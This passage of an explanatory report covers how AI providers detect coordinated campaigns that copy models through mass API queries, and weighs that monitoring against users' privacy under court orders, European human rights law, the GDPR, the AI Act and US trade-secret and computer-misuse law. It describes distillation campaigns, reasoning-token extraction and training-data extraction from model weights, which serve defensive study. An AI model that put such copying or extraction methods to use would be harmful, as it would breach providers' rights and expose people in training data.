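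An ordinary hash changes completely when one word of the prompt changes, so comparing hashes misses prompts that vary. Hashing also doesn't hide text that someone can guess. A company that receives the hash of a short question containing a phone number could try every possible number until one matched. Providers should therefore share hashes only of long templates that appear in many accounts, and leave out anything a customer typed into them.

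Each shared indicator should also come with a confidence level and an expiry date. If one provider wrongly lists the pharmacy's server, others may cut it off too, and the pharmacy might not know whom to ask for a correction.

### Measuring success

According to 新智元, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that it was banning thousands to tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week, and that bans had risen sharply over the summer. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts.

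These numbers show that the companies are acting, but not that copying has become harder. A provider might ban more accounts because its detector has improved, copiers are opening more accounts, or it is banning more honest users. Copiers can also plan for bans. CNAS found a reseller that lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses.

A better measure is how much useful material still reaches copiers. OpenAI's stated aim, according to 新智元, is for copiers to get less material, more slowly and at a higher cost. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives a direct measure of one part of this, Anthropic's reported cut of 90% to 99% in the reasoning tokens distillers extract. If the same reduction applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 million and 15 million would remain. The higher number is almost as large as the total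 Anthropic disclosed in February.

The provider also has to estimate how many accounts it missed. Suppose one team searches for shared payments and finds 600 fraudulent accounts, while another searches for similar prompts and finds 500. If 300 accounts are on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's accounts. It has probably found about half of all fraudulent accounts too, so the total would be about 1,000. Together the teams have found 800, so about 200 remain. The true number would be higher if well-hidden accounts tend to escape both searches.

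A provider can check this estimate by letting a small authorised team run a copying campaign without telling its investigators, then measuring how many answers the team collects before anyone notices. Training a surrogate on those answers, with the matched comparison described earlier, shows whether they were enough to improve it. The provider should publish that result alongside the cost to the copier, the time to detection and the share of bans it later reversed. Reversals reveal only some of the mistaken bans, because many honest customers will leave without appealing, so someone also has to review a random sample of unchallenged bans.

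## Keeping security monitoring within users' privacy rights

A provider has to keep records about all its customers to find the copiers among them. In the worked example above, 24,000 of 10 million accounts were fraudulent, so 99.76% of the people the detector watched were honest. How much privacy they lose depends on what the provider records, how long it keeps the records and who can access them.

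### What each measure costs honest users

Reading prompts reveals the most about users. A question about taking ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets reveals a medical condition to a reviewer, even one looking only for signs of copying. Storing prompts prolongs this exposure and lets a reviewer combine questions that reveal little separately. Someone who asks the pharmacy about folic acid, nausea and safe painkillers in the same month is probably pregnant, even though no single question mentions it. Logs without text still show when a person is awake and roughly where they connect from.

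Identity checks attach a legal name to these records. A customer who would ask about HIV medicines under an invented username may not ask at all if the service requires a passport first. The provider, or a company it hires, also ends up holding identity documents that could attract thieves.

When companies share account data, each learns that a person also uses a competitor's service, and if one company wrongly suspects that person, the others may too. Silently altering answers requires no new data about users, but the provider has to keep a list of suspects, which will include some honest people.

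### What providers keep in 2026

AI providers usually keep business customers' monitoring logs for up to 30 days. OpenAI's *Your data*, a guide for API customers, sets this limit for abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and answers. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if this is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm". Approved customers can choose zero data retention, which keeps their prompts and answers out of these logs. Even then, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

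Anthropic ended zero retention for its most capable models on 9 June 2026. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days, even for customers who use the models through a cloud company. Anthropic's reason is that some attacks can be detected only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question.

Anthropic keeps new consumer chats for five years if the user allows training on them, according to *Anthropic Privacy Update* (2025). It has separate retention periods for chats that its software flags as breaking its rules, and the same periods apply to business products, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data*.

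| Records | How long the provider keeps them |
|---|---|
| OpenAI API prompts and answers, default settings | Up to 30 days in abuse logs |
| OpenAI API prompts and answers, zero retention | Not kept, apart from flagged images |
| Business customers' use of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 30 days |
| Consumer chats with Claude, training allowed | Five years |
| Claude chats flagged as breaking the rules | Up to two years |
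| Safety scores for flagged chats | Up to seven years |

The safety scores are the biggest risk to a wrongly flagged customer, because Anthropic may delete the chat after two years and keep the score for another five. Without the chat, nobody can check whether the score was right. Anthropic can also use flagged chats to improve its detection of harmful content even if the user has opted out of training, according to the May 2026 copy of its policy in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*.

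Zero retention at OpenAI is also conditional, because OpenAI can withdraw it from a particular customer for a particular model after written notice. It may then store the content in encrypted logs that staff can't review unless the law requires it. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may instead keep flagged content and let staff read it.

If the pharmacy promises customers that nobody keeps their questions, switching models could therefore make that promise false. The pharmacy should check each model's terms and tell customers about the exceptions.

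### Whether privacy has to yield to security

Suppose someone steals the pharmacy's API key and, over two weeks, uses its account to send 200,000 questions designed to copy the model, mixed in with the usual 10,000 customer questions a day. The provider catches the thief because its log contains thousands of variations on one template. Six months later, an intruder breaks into the provider's systems and copies the log.

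Keeping the whole log puts users' privacy at risk even if only computers read it, because people can steal it. Those who think privacy must yield to security would keep it anyway, because it was used to catch the thief. The American judge Richard Posner defended a version of this view in 2005, when writing about intelligence agencies. He argued that computers sifting through personal data don't invade anyone's privacy, since a computer is not a sentient being, and that the sifting keeps most data from human eyes. But if the provider keeps prompts for a year, an intruder who steals the log gets 3.65 million medical questions. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million lines of logs that included chat histories.

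In *Nothing to Hide* (2011), the legal scholar Daniel Solove calls the choice between privacy and security a false one. He argues that people usually compare a security measure with no measure, when the real alternative is the same measure with oversight. For example, the police can still tap telephones when the law requires them to get a warrant. Only the security lost through oversight should therefore count against privacy, and that loss is often small. The provider could require a stated reason and a second person's approval before anyone reads the pharmacy's log, and would still catch the thief. Oversight works well against curious employees but does little to stop an intruder from copying the whole database.

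Collecting less data, as Solove and Hartzog recommend, protects users better against the intruder. If the provider deletes prompts after 30 days, the intruder gets 300,000 of them instead of 3.65 million. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, the lecturer Ryan Kriger similarly says of OpenAI that a company that really cared about privacy would collect and keep less.

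Early deletion makes a theft harder to investigate if the provider first notices it two months later, when the thief's prompts are gone. The provider can reduce this problem by keeping counts of each account's traffic for longer and by saving a suspicious account's prompts once it opens an investigation. In this case, Solove's oversight and Solove and Hartzog's deletion work best together, because deletion limits what anyone can take and oversight controls who reads the rest. Slow campaigns that a provider discovers late give some support to the view that privacy must yield, but they are a reason to keep the records of a few suspects, not everyone's.

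### When a court demands the conversations

Litigants, as well as intruders, may want the log. In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs because they might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve all its logs. On 13 May, however, Wang's *Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. District Judge Sidney Stein declined to reconsider the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The order also covered chats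 deleted for unrelated reasons, such as a conversation about a divorce. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended that September.

In November 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million consumer chats with identifying details removed. The chats came from a random sample covering December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The sample would therefore not have included the pharmacy's customers.

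OpenAI had offered to search for chats that involved the publishers' articles and hand over only those. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang refused and that Stein upheld her orders in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that chats without the publishers' content could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. Wang considered users sufficiently protected by the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the publishers could use the data.

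Removing those details proved difficult. According to a later motion by the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026), OpenAI's first version contained more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per chat. Wang called it "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January 2026. Fewer redactions make the chats more useful as evidence, but probably also make it easier to recognise someone from the details of their story.

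In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these predate OpenAI's filter against reproducing protected books and articles. The two sides must agree on how to remove identifying details from the chats, according to the order as quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows the litigation.

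In July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it deleted billions of chats after the lawsuit began and misled the court about its ability to search its logs. They want the jury to hear about the deletions. OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a timeline with entries up to 30 October 2026, lists no decision on the motion.

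OpenAI is not the only provider affected, as Anthropic agreed to produce a sample of five million records in a lawsuit brought by music publishers. The safest time for a provider to shorten its retention period is before any dispute, because deleting relevant records after a lawsuit begins can lead to penalties. Even a short retention period can't guarantee deletion, since a court can order the provider to keep records it would normally delete.

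### The European test and *Podchasov v. Russia*

The American judges weighed users' privacy against the needs of a lawsuit. European human rights law uses a more structured test. Under Article 8 of the European Convention, the basis of *I v. Finland*, a state can interfere with private life only if the interference passes four tests:

- **Legality.** The law allows it and is clear enough for people to foresee how it may affect them.
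- **Legitimate aim.** It serves one of the purposes listed in Article 8, such as preventing crime or protecting other people's rights.
- **Necessity.** It answers a pressing need that a less intrusive measure would not meet.
- **Proportionality.** Its benefits justify the harm to privacy, taking into account the safeguards against abuse.

In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights applied this test to a Russian law that required messaging services to store records of everyone's communications for a year and the contents for six months. The services also had to give the authorities whatever was needed to decrypt messages, as EFF, a digital rights organisation, explains. The Russian security service ordered Telegram to help decrypt the chats of six terrorism suspects. Telegram replied that it could not do this without weakening encryption for all its users. Podchasov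 used Telegram but was not one of the six.

The court found that Russia had violated his rights. Storing his data was an interference even if no official ever looked at it, and the law gave too little protection against abuse because the security service could access stored data without showing the company any authorisation. The court also found the duty to decrypt disproportionate because a weakness built in to monitor six suspects would put every user at risk, and criminals could exploit it too.

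Voorhoof (2024), in *European Court of Human Rights*, considers the judgment highly relevant to every state bound by the Convention. The judgment also matters to AI providers, because a master key to decrypt suspected copiers' prompts would weaken the encryption of every other customer's prompts.

### A year of prompts, or 30 days

The same test can help a provider choose between keeping all prompts for a year, and keeping traffic statistics for a year but prompts for only 30 days. The Convention directly binds only states, so a court would probably give a private provider more freedom than a state. A court would apply the full test to a law that forced providers to keep prompts for a year.

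**Legality** depends on how the provider writes its rules. Customers should be able to learn what it keeps, for how long and when it makes exceptions. A clause allowing longer storage whenever "reasonably necessary" makes the storage period and its exceptions harder to predict, so the provider should list the events that extend the period.

Both choices have a **legitimate aim**, since stopping fraud and protecting a company's property safeguard the rights of others. The aim also limits what the provider may do with the records. For example, the need to stop copiers doesn't justify later using the prompts for advertising.

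The choices differ most on **necessity**. The campaigns that Anthropic linked to DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi lasted 14 to 20 days, and OpenAI says it stopped the July 2026 operation within 28 days of the first activity. Thirty days of stored prompts would have covered each of them if the provider had noticed in time. Alibaba's campaign lasted about three months, but at 1.6 million exchanges a day, any 30 days of it would have contained about 48 million exchanges, which is ample evidence of copying. A year of prompts would mainly help reconstruct the early stages of a slow campaign, and the provider can learn much of that from traffic statistics.

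The shorter period supports **proportionality** because it leaves about 8% as many prompts for an intruder or court to obtain. But the Russian law failed the proportionality test even though it also set a shorter retention period for contents than for other records. The provider therefore still needs safeguards, such as approval before anyone reads a prompt and a way for users to complain.

The provider also has to be careful about what it counts as statistics, because a year of exact times and network addresses could reveal a great deal about a customer's life. Daily totals of requests and tokens per account would usually be enough to notice a sudden rise in traffic. The provider could delete network addresses along with the prompts after 30 days, unless it has linked them to a suspected campaign.

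With these limits, keeping prompts for 30 days and statistics for a year passes the test much more easily. A provider that wants to keep all prompts for a year should first show, from its own past investigations, how many campaigns it would otherwise have missed.

### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Anthropic described one way to reduce human reading in 2024, with a system called Clio:

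1. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out names and other private details.
2. Software turns the descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones.
3. A language model gives each group a title and a summary.
4. The system discards groups with too few users, and a model checks the remaining summaries for private information.

An analyst sees only the groups. In one case, Clio revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. The pattern across accounts broke Anthropic's rules, although no single conversation did. A provider needs this kind of evidence to find organised copying.

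The software still reads every conversation, and a summary can reveal something private if the checks fail. For safety investigations, Anthropic also allows a few authorised employees to trace results back to accounts.

In 2025, Google researchers introduced Urania, which adds differential privacy to this kind of analysis. For example, if each account can change a count by at most one, a guarantee of ε = 1 requires random noise that typically changes the total by only one or two. An analyst could still see that about 5,000 accounts had used the same template, but couldn't tell whether a particular person had. The same guarantee makes the method useless for finding a copier who works from one account. The provider can use it to detect a campaign, but finding the accounts involved requires a separate search with separate permission.

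For that search, the provider can review prompts on demand. Under Anthropic's policy for its most capable models, no employee can read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in controlled circumstances, such as when software flags possible harm, and the system records each access in a log that reviewers can't change. The hospital in *I v. Finland* had no adequate record of access.

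The provider can also mask personal details before a reviewer sees a prompt. OpenAI has released a model, Privacy Filter, that marks names, addresses, passwords and five other kinds of detail. A reviewer seldom needs these details to recognise a copied template. Masking would not hide an unusual illness or family situation, though, so the reviewer should still see as few prompts as possible.

### Checking identity without learning a name

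A provider that wants to stop one person from opening thousands of accounts doesn't need to know who the person is. It needs to know only that each account belongs to a different person. The cryptographer David Chaum's blind signatures, from the early 1980s, make this possible if a separate organisation checks identity documents:

1. The customer's software chooses a random token *m* and disguises it by multiplying it by *r*^*e*, where *r* is another random number.
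2. The checking organisation looks at the customer's passport, confirms that this person has not had a token this year, and signs the disguised number with its secret key *d*.
3. The customer's software divides the result by *r*, which leaves a valid signature on the original token.
4. The customer gives the token and signature to the AI provider, which accepts each token once.

The method works because the disguise comes off after signing:

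(*m* × *r*^*e*)^*d* = *m*^*d* × *r* (mod *n*)

Here *e* and *n* are public, and "mod *n*" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*. For example, if *n* = 33, *e* = 3, *d* = 7, the token is 5 and *r* = 2, the organisation sees 7 and returns 28. The customer divides 28 by 2 to get 14. The provider calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. This matches the token, so the signature is valid. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

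The organisation knows the customer's name but never sees the token, which the provider sees without the name. If the customer opens the account immediately after the check, the two could still make a good guess at whose token it is by comparing times, so the software should delay opening the account.

With this system, a campaign using 24,000 accounts would need identity documents from 24,000 people. A copier could still buy stolen identities or pay people for their tokens. People without a passport or similar document would need another way to get access, and a wrongly banned customer couldn't just open a new account. The provider should therefore require a token only for heavy use, and let people ask about their medicines without one.

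### Bans, appeals and secretly altered answers

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, across all kinds of violations. If only 1% of those bans were mistakes, they would have affected 114,000 accounts. In a useful appeal, the customer learns which rule they allegedly broke, and someone who didn't make the first decision reviews the evidence.

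If the provider deletes the prompts after 30 days and the customer appeals a ban on day 40, neither side can show what happened. The nurse in *I v. Finland* lost in the Finnish courts for a similar reason. The provider should keep the evidence behind a ban separately from other logs until the time for an appeal has passed, and then delete it along with any safety score that the appeal has overturned.

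The American agencies advise subtly altering the answers given to customers suspected of copying a model. The main objection is that customers can't appeal against a measure they don't know about. Honest customers under suspicion might rely on a wrong answer about a medicine, a contract or a piece of code.

Secretly altering answers to suspected copiers is hard to reconcile with the European test. Customers can't foresee the measure if the provider's terms don't mention it, and a visible limit on requests is a less harmful way to slow a suspected copier. Secrecy does have a real advantage, because a copier who notices a ban opens new accounts, while one who doesn't notice altered answers wastes time and money on bad data. The provider could disclose in its terms that it sometimes alters answers, without saying when. This would make the practice easier to foresee, but a customer asking about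 blood pressure tablets still wouldn't know whether to trust the reply.

A provider that insists on altering answers should at least restrict this to accounts that a person has reviewed, exclude subjects where errors are dangerous, and set a date for telling the customer about it. For most providers, a limit that the customer can see would be simpler and fairer.

### When the provider can't read the prompts

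Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, may need a service whose provider can't read their prompts. The provider can still see the number, size and timing of requests and who pays for them, but it can't see whether 40 accounts are sending the same template. The detector by Liu and colleagues wouldn't work on such a service, because it compares the meanings of questions.

OpenAI is trying to reduce this conflict with a system called Private Safety Processing, described in its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer stores the prompts and answers on its own computers, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. Automated software looks for misuse across related conversations and sends OpenAI only the type of activity and its severity. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts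 this with Anthropic's 30-day rule.

In this system, software reads the prompts instead of people. Posner's argument applies more strongly here because OpenAI's staff have no readable copy of the stored prompts. Customers still have to trust that the software does only what OpenAI describes. When OpenAI announced the system in August 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders couldn't check the main claim until OpenAI published its technical paper. OpenAI's API guide now refers to that paper, but a paper can't prove which software is running. Attestation by a trusted execution environment could help prove it.

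Software that can detect copying could also detect other things, such as conversations about a planned strike or a leaked document. Customers could rule this out by inspecting the detection rules, but publishing the rules would help copiers avoid detection. An independent auditor could inspect the rules in confidence, though customers would have to trust the auditor.

The design also makes false alarms harder to resolve, because OpenAI's staff can't check them by reading the prompts. The customer can appeal by sharing the prompts, but a hospital may then have to choose between losing the service and showing OpenAI its patients' questions. The hospital could offer a masked sample first, or let an auditor read the prompts on its own premises. Because the customer controls the storage or the key, a dishonest one may try to withhold the conversations that would expose it.

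A provider can limit this risk by verifying organisations before it agrees not to read their queries and answers. OpenAI, for example, requires approval for zero retention. The provider can also cap how much these organisations use the service, but a cap low enough to stop copying would shut out ordinary businesses too. Zhang and colleagues trained their surrogate on the answers to 10,000 questions, which is the number the pharmacy needs each day.

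## Meeting the legal duties on security, privacy and disclosure

The European Convention directly binds only states. The main laws for private companies in the European Union are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data, and the AI Act, which regulates AI systems and models. The European Commission proposed changes to both in November 2025, in the Digital Omnibus package. By December 2026, only the changes to the AI Act had become law.

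### What the Digital Omnibus has changed so far

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, explains that the regulation postpones most duties for high-risk AI systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products such as medical devices.

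The GDPR changes are still under negotiation. The Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, partly to make AI training easier. The member states agreed their own position on 21 October, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that they kept the existing definition, which they had defended since February. They would also let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of "legitimate interest", as long as people can object, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026).

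Rudl expected the European Parliament to agree on its position in February 2027. In December, however, the business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that a split in Parliament's largest political group had halted the talks. The old GDPR rules apply in full until both institutions adopt a text.

### Whether a model contains personal data

The GDPR applies to a model's weights only if they contain personal data, and regulators have disagreed about whether they can.

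In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models store no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and turns them into numerical relationships, and the authority reasoned that none of these refers to a person by itself. It added that a model may produce someone's correct address by chance, and that extraction attacks usually take disproportionate effort. On this view, storing the weights is not processing personal data, although the GDPR still covers the training and any personal data in the answers.

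The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, disagreed that December. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) holds that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if both of these are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

- someone extracts that person's data directly from the model;
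- someone obtains it by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

Regulators have to consider all the "means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) or by anyone else, including people who were never meant to have the model. They look at the cost and time involved, the available technology and what else an attacker might know. A model can therefore stop being anonymous when its owner publishes it or when somebody invents a better attack.

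The extraction research supports the EDPB's view over Hamburg's. A model might produce a work email address by chance if the address follows the company's usual pattern, but it can't reproduce thousands of words of a novel that way. However, this doesn't show that every model holds retrievable details about every person in its training data, so the EDPB is right to require a separate assessment of each model.

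In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice decided a related question in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, without telling these people that Deloitte might receive them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them.

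The court held that coded data isn't necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it had no reasonable way of identifying who wrote them. But the duty to inform people depended on whether the agency could identify them when it collected the comments, and it could. A model could therefore contain personal data for a hospital that holds the original records but not for a company that receives only the weights. The company would still have to consider what it could learn by combining the model's answers with other information.

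The member states want to write more of this approach into law. The Council of the EU's March draft, *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), states that information isn't personal data for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. A Council working paper would move the "means reasonably likely" test from the GDPR's preamble into its binding articles. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects to tests centred on one organisation because people can also be identified by inference and by linking datasets. This objection is particularly relevant to published models, which anyone can combine with whatever data they have.

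### Applying the test to patient records

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an open model to draft discharge letters, using letters about 50,000 patients. The hospital wants to call the model anonymous and share it.

The EDPB would not consider the hospital's model anonymous if it were designed to answer questions about particular patients from its training data. Because the model drafts letters instead, its anonymity needs closer assessment. The hospital plants 300 invented patients in the training data, and no test recovers any of them. This gives 95% confidence that the leak rate for similar records is below about 1%, but a 1% rate among the 50,000 real patients would still be 500 people. To show in the same way that the rate is below one in 50,000, the hospital would need about 150,000 invented patients, three times the number of real ones.

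Testing alone therefore can't realistically show that the risk is insignificant for every patient. The EDPB also warns that withstanding known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks. It calls privacy-preserving training methods such as differential privacy a crucial part of the assessment. The hospital's differential privacy guarantee should cover each patient as a whole rather than each letter separately.

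The EDPB also accepts that regulators may expect different levels of testing depending on whether a model is internal or public. The table shows how this might apply to the hospital.

| Who gets the model | Whom the hospital has to consider | Case for anonymity |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff only | Curious employees and intruders who copy the weights | Possible with strong evidence |
| Other hospitals, through an API | The same people, plus users who send many queries | Harder |
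| Anyone, as a download | People with unlimited queries, new attacks and knowledge of a patient's history | Very hard without a strong privacy guarantee |

A regulator would want to see the evidence in writing. From the EDPB's list, the hospital's file should include:

- where the letters came from, why the hospital needed them and what it removed;
- the training method, including any differential privacy guarantee and whom it covers;
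- the hospital's assessment of the risks to patients and its data protection officer's advice;
- who attacked the model, when and how, and what they found;
- who can reach the weights, and what the hospital told recipients about the remaining risk.

The results should include the most exposed patients. If the regulator can't confirm from this file that the measures worked, it can find that the hospital failed its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted a patient's data. A hospital that fine-tuned its model without differential privacy would be safer assuming that the weights contain personal data.

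### Erasure requests and unlawful training

A patient then asks the hospital to erase their data. The hospital usually has one month to respond, or up to three for complex requests. It may have a legal duty to keep the medical record, but that doesn't automatically justify keeping the patient's data in a letter-drafting model.

If the model is anonymous, the request covers the training files and logs but not the weights. Otherwise, it can also cover the weights, and the hospital may have to retrain the model or use unlearning methods. The hospital also has to tell anyone who received the model, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. On Hamburg's view, the hospital could instead block the patient's details from the model's answers, but that would probably not satisfy the EDPB, because the details would still be in the weights.

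Organisations that use someone else's model also have to consider how the developer trained it. If the weights contain personal data, the EDPB expects the organisation to check where the data came from and whether a court or regulator found the training unlawful. The pharmacy should ask its provider both questions before signing a contract. If the developer broke the law in training but then made the model truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the earlier violation shouldn't affect later use of the model.

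### What security the GDPR requires

Article 5 of the GDPR requires appropriate security for personal data and makes the controller responsible for demonstrating it. Article 32 requires controllers, and the companies that process data for them, to weigh the risk to people against the state of the art and the cost of protection. It mentions encryption, replacing names with codes, and regular testing, but sets no fixed list of measures.

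The Court of Justice explained how to apply this in case C-340/21 in December 2023. Hackers had broken into Bulgaria's tax agency, and data about more than six million people had appeared online. One of those people sued for about €510 because she feared that someone would misuse her data.

The court held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that the security was inadequate. But the agency had to prove that its measures were appropriate, and it couldn't escape liability just because criminals had caused the damage. A well-founded fear of misuse can also count as damage, though the person claiming it has to prove it.

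This puts claimants in a much better position than the nurse in *I v. Finland*, whom the Finnish courts expected to prove unlawful access. If a stranger extracts a patient's diagnosis from a hospital's model, the hospital has to show what it did to prevent this. Published attacks are part of the state of the art, so a hospital that never tested for them would have difficulty showing that it took the necessary steps.

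### Reporting a leak

Under Article 33, the controller must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Unauthorised disclosure counts as a breach, so there will often be a breach when a model reveals one patient's details to another. If the pharmacy's AI provider notices the leak first, it must tell the pharmacy, as controller, without undue delay.

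The Digital Omnibus would extend the deadline to 96 hours, or Friday afternoon in this example. Hickman, quoted by White & Case (2026), expects the change to make little practical difference because companies can give only a rough first report by either deadline. The Commission also wants companies to notify regulators only of high-risk breaches.

Under Article 34, the controller must also tell the affected people if the breach is likely to put them at high risk, unless encryption makes the data unreadable to anyone not authorised to access it. A provider couldn't have relied on that exception for the reasoning blocks that strangers decoded through their own accounts in 2026, because the encryption hadn't stopped those strangers from reading the contents.

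What an owner has to report after a theft also depends on whether the model is anonymous. If an intruder copies a hospital's model and the weights contain patients' data, the hospital has to treat this as a possible personal data breach. The theft of an anonymous model isn't a personal data breach, though it may cause serious commercial harm.

### The AI Act's security duties

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against "confidentiality attacks", a term broad enough to cover extracting training data or the model itself. The Digital Omnibus delays this duty until December 2027 for a hospital system that ranks emergency patients by urgency, but the GDPR's security duties already apply to that system.

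Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must test them against attacks, report serious incidents and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and White & Case notes that the delay affects only the chapter on high-risk systems.

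Providers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice of July 2025 to show that they comply. Under its security chapter, a provider states which attackers it intends to stop, including outsiders and its own staff, and protects the weights with measures such as encryption and strict access controls. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights. The security commitments don't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download. They mainly address theft of the weights, so a provider that follows them may still have done little to prevent copying through the API.

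### Security law in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, including poor security and broken privacy promises, and has ordered companies to delete models built with improperly obtained data. Hospitals and health insurers have separate security duties and must notify patients of a breach within 60 days of discovering it. Every state has its own breach law. Since January 2025, California's privacy law has specified that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, which settles for the state part of the question that divided the EDPB and Hamburg. Another California law, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights.

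### Whether reverse engineering is unlawful

Trade secret law generally allows reverse engineering. A company may buy a competitor's machine and take it apart to learn how it works. Article 3 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943) permits people to observe, study, disassemble or test a product that is publicly available, or one that they lawfully possess and have no valid duty to refrain from examining. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act likewise excludes reverse engineering from its definition of "improper means".

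An AI provider can still object to how someone copied its system. It can bring four kinds of claim, but each has a weakness against someone who did so only by asking the system questions.

| Claim | What the provider has to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | The copier improperly obtained information that the provider took reasonable steps to keep secret | Any customer can see ordinary answers |
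| Contract | The copier accepted the terms of service and broke them | Someone who buys transcripts from a reseller may never have accepted them |
| Computer misuse | The copier got past a restriction on access | An ordinary account gives permission to ask questions |
| Copyright | The copier reproduced protected expression that the provider owns | A model's answers usually have no human author |

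Contracts are the simplest protection when the provider knows who the copier is. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation*, a 2015 case about flight prices, the Court of Justice allowed a database owner to restrict the database's use by contract even if it had no copyright or similar protection. But EU software law allows anyone with the right to use a copy of a program to observe how it works, and cancels contract terms that forbid this. The rule applies more clearly to someone studying downloaded software than to someone sending questions to a server. American courts also limit such contracts. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X over the copying of public posts, partly because enforcing X's terms would have created a private version of copyright.

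Copyright is the provider's weakest claim. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, points out that US copyright requires a human author, as a court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and doesn't protect ideas or methods. A surrogate that learns to solve problems the way the original does therefore copies something copyright doesn't cover. If an answer repeats a passage from a novel, the rights to that passage belong to the novelist.

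Liability for computer misuse depends more on the copier's conduct. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, explains that under the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren*, breaking a website's terms generally doesn't violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In that case, a police officer searched a database he was allowed to use, but for a forbidden purpose. In *United States v. Cuomo*, by contrast, an appeals court upheld convictions of people who entered other people's credentials on a public website to reach protected records. A banned copier who returns with stolen credentials is much closer to *Cuomo* than to *Van Buren*.

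### Whether distillation is theft

Sokhansanj concludes that distillation isn't theft, because the copier never takes the weights or source code and receives only the kind of answers available to other customers. If every breach of the terms of service were theft, the concept of theft would have no limit. He would rather governments pursued the use of false identities and stolen credentials, and helped AI companies share information about it. Property rights in a model's answers could strengthen a few large companies that themselves drew on other people's writing and open software.

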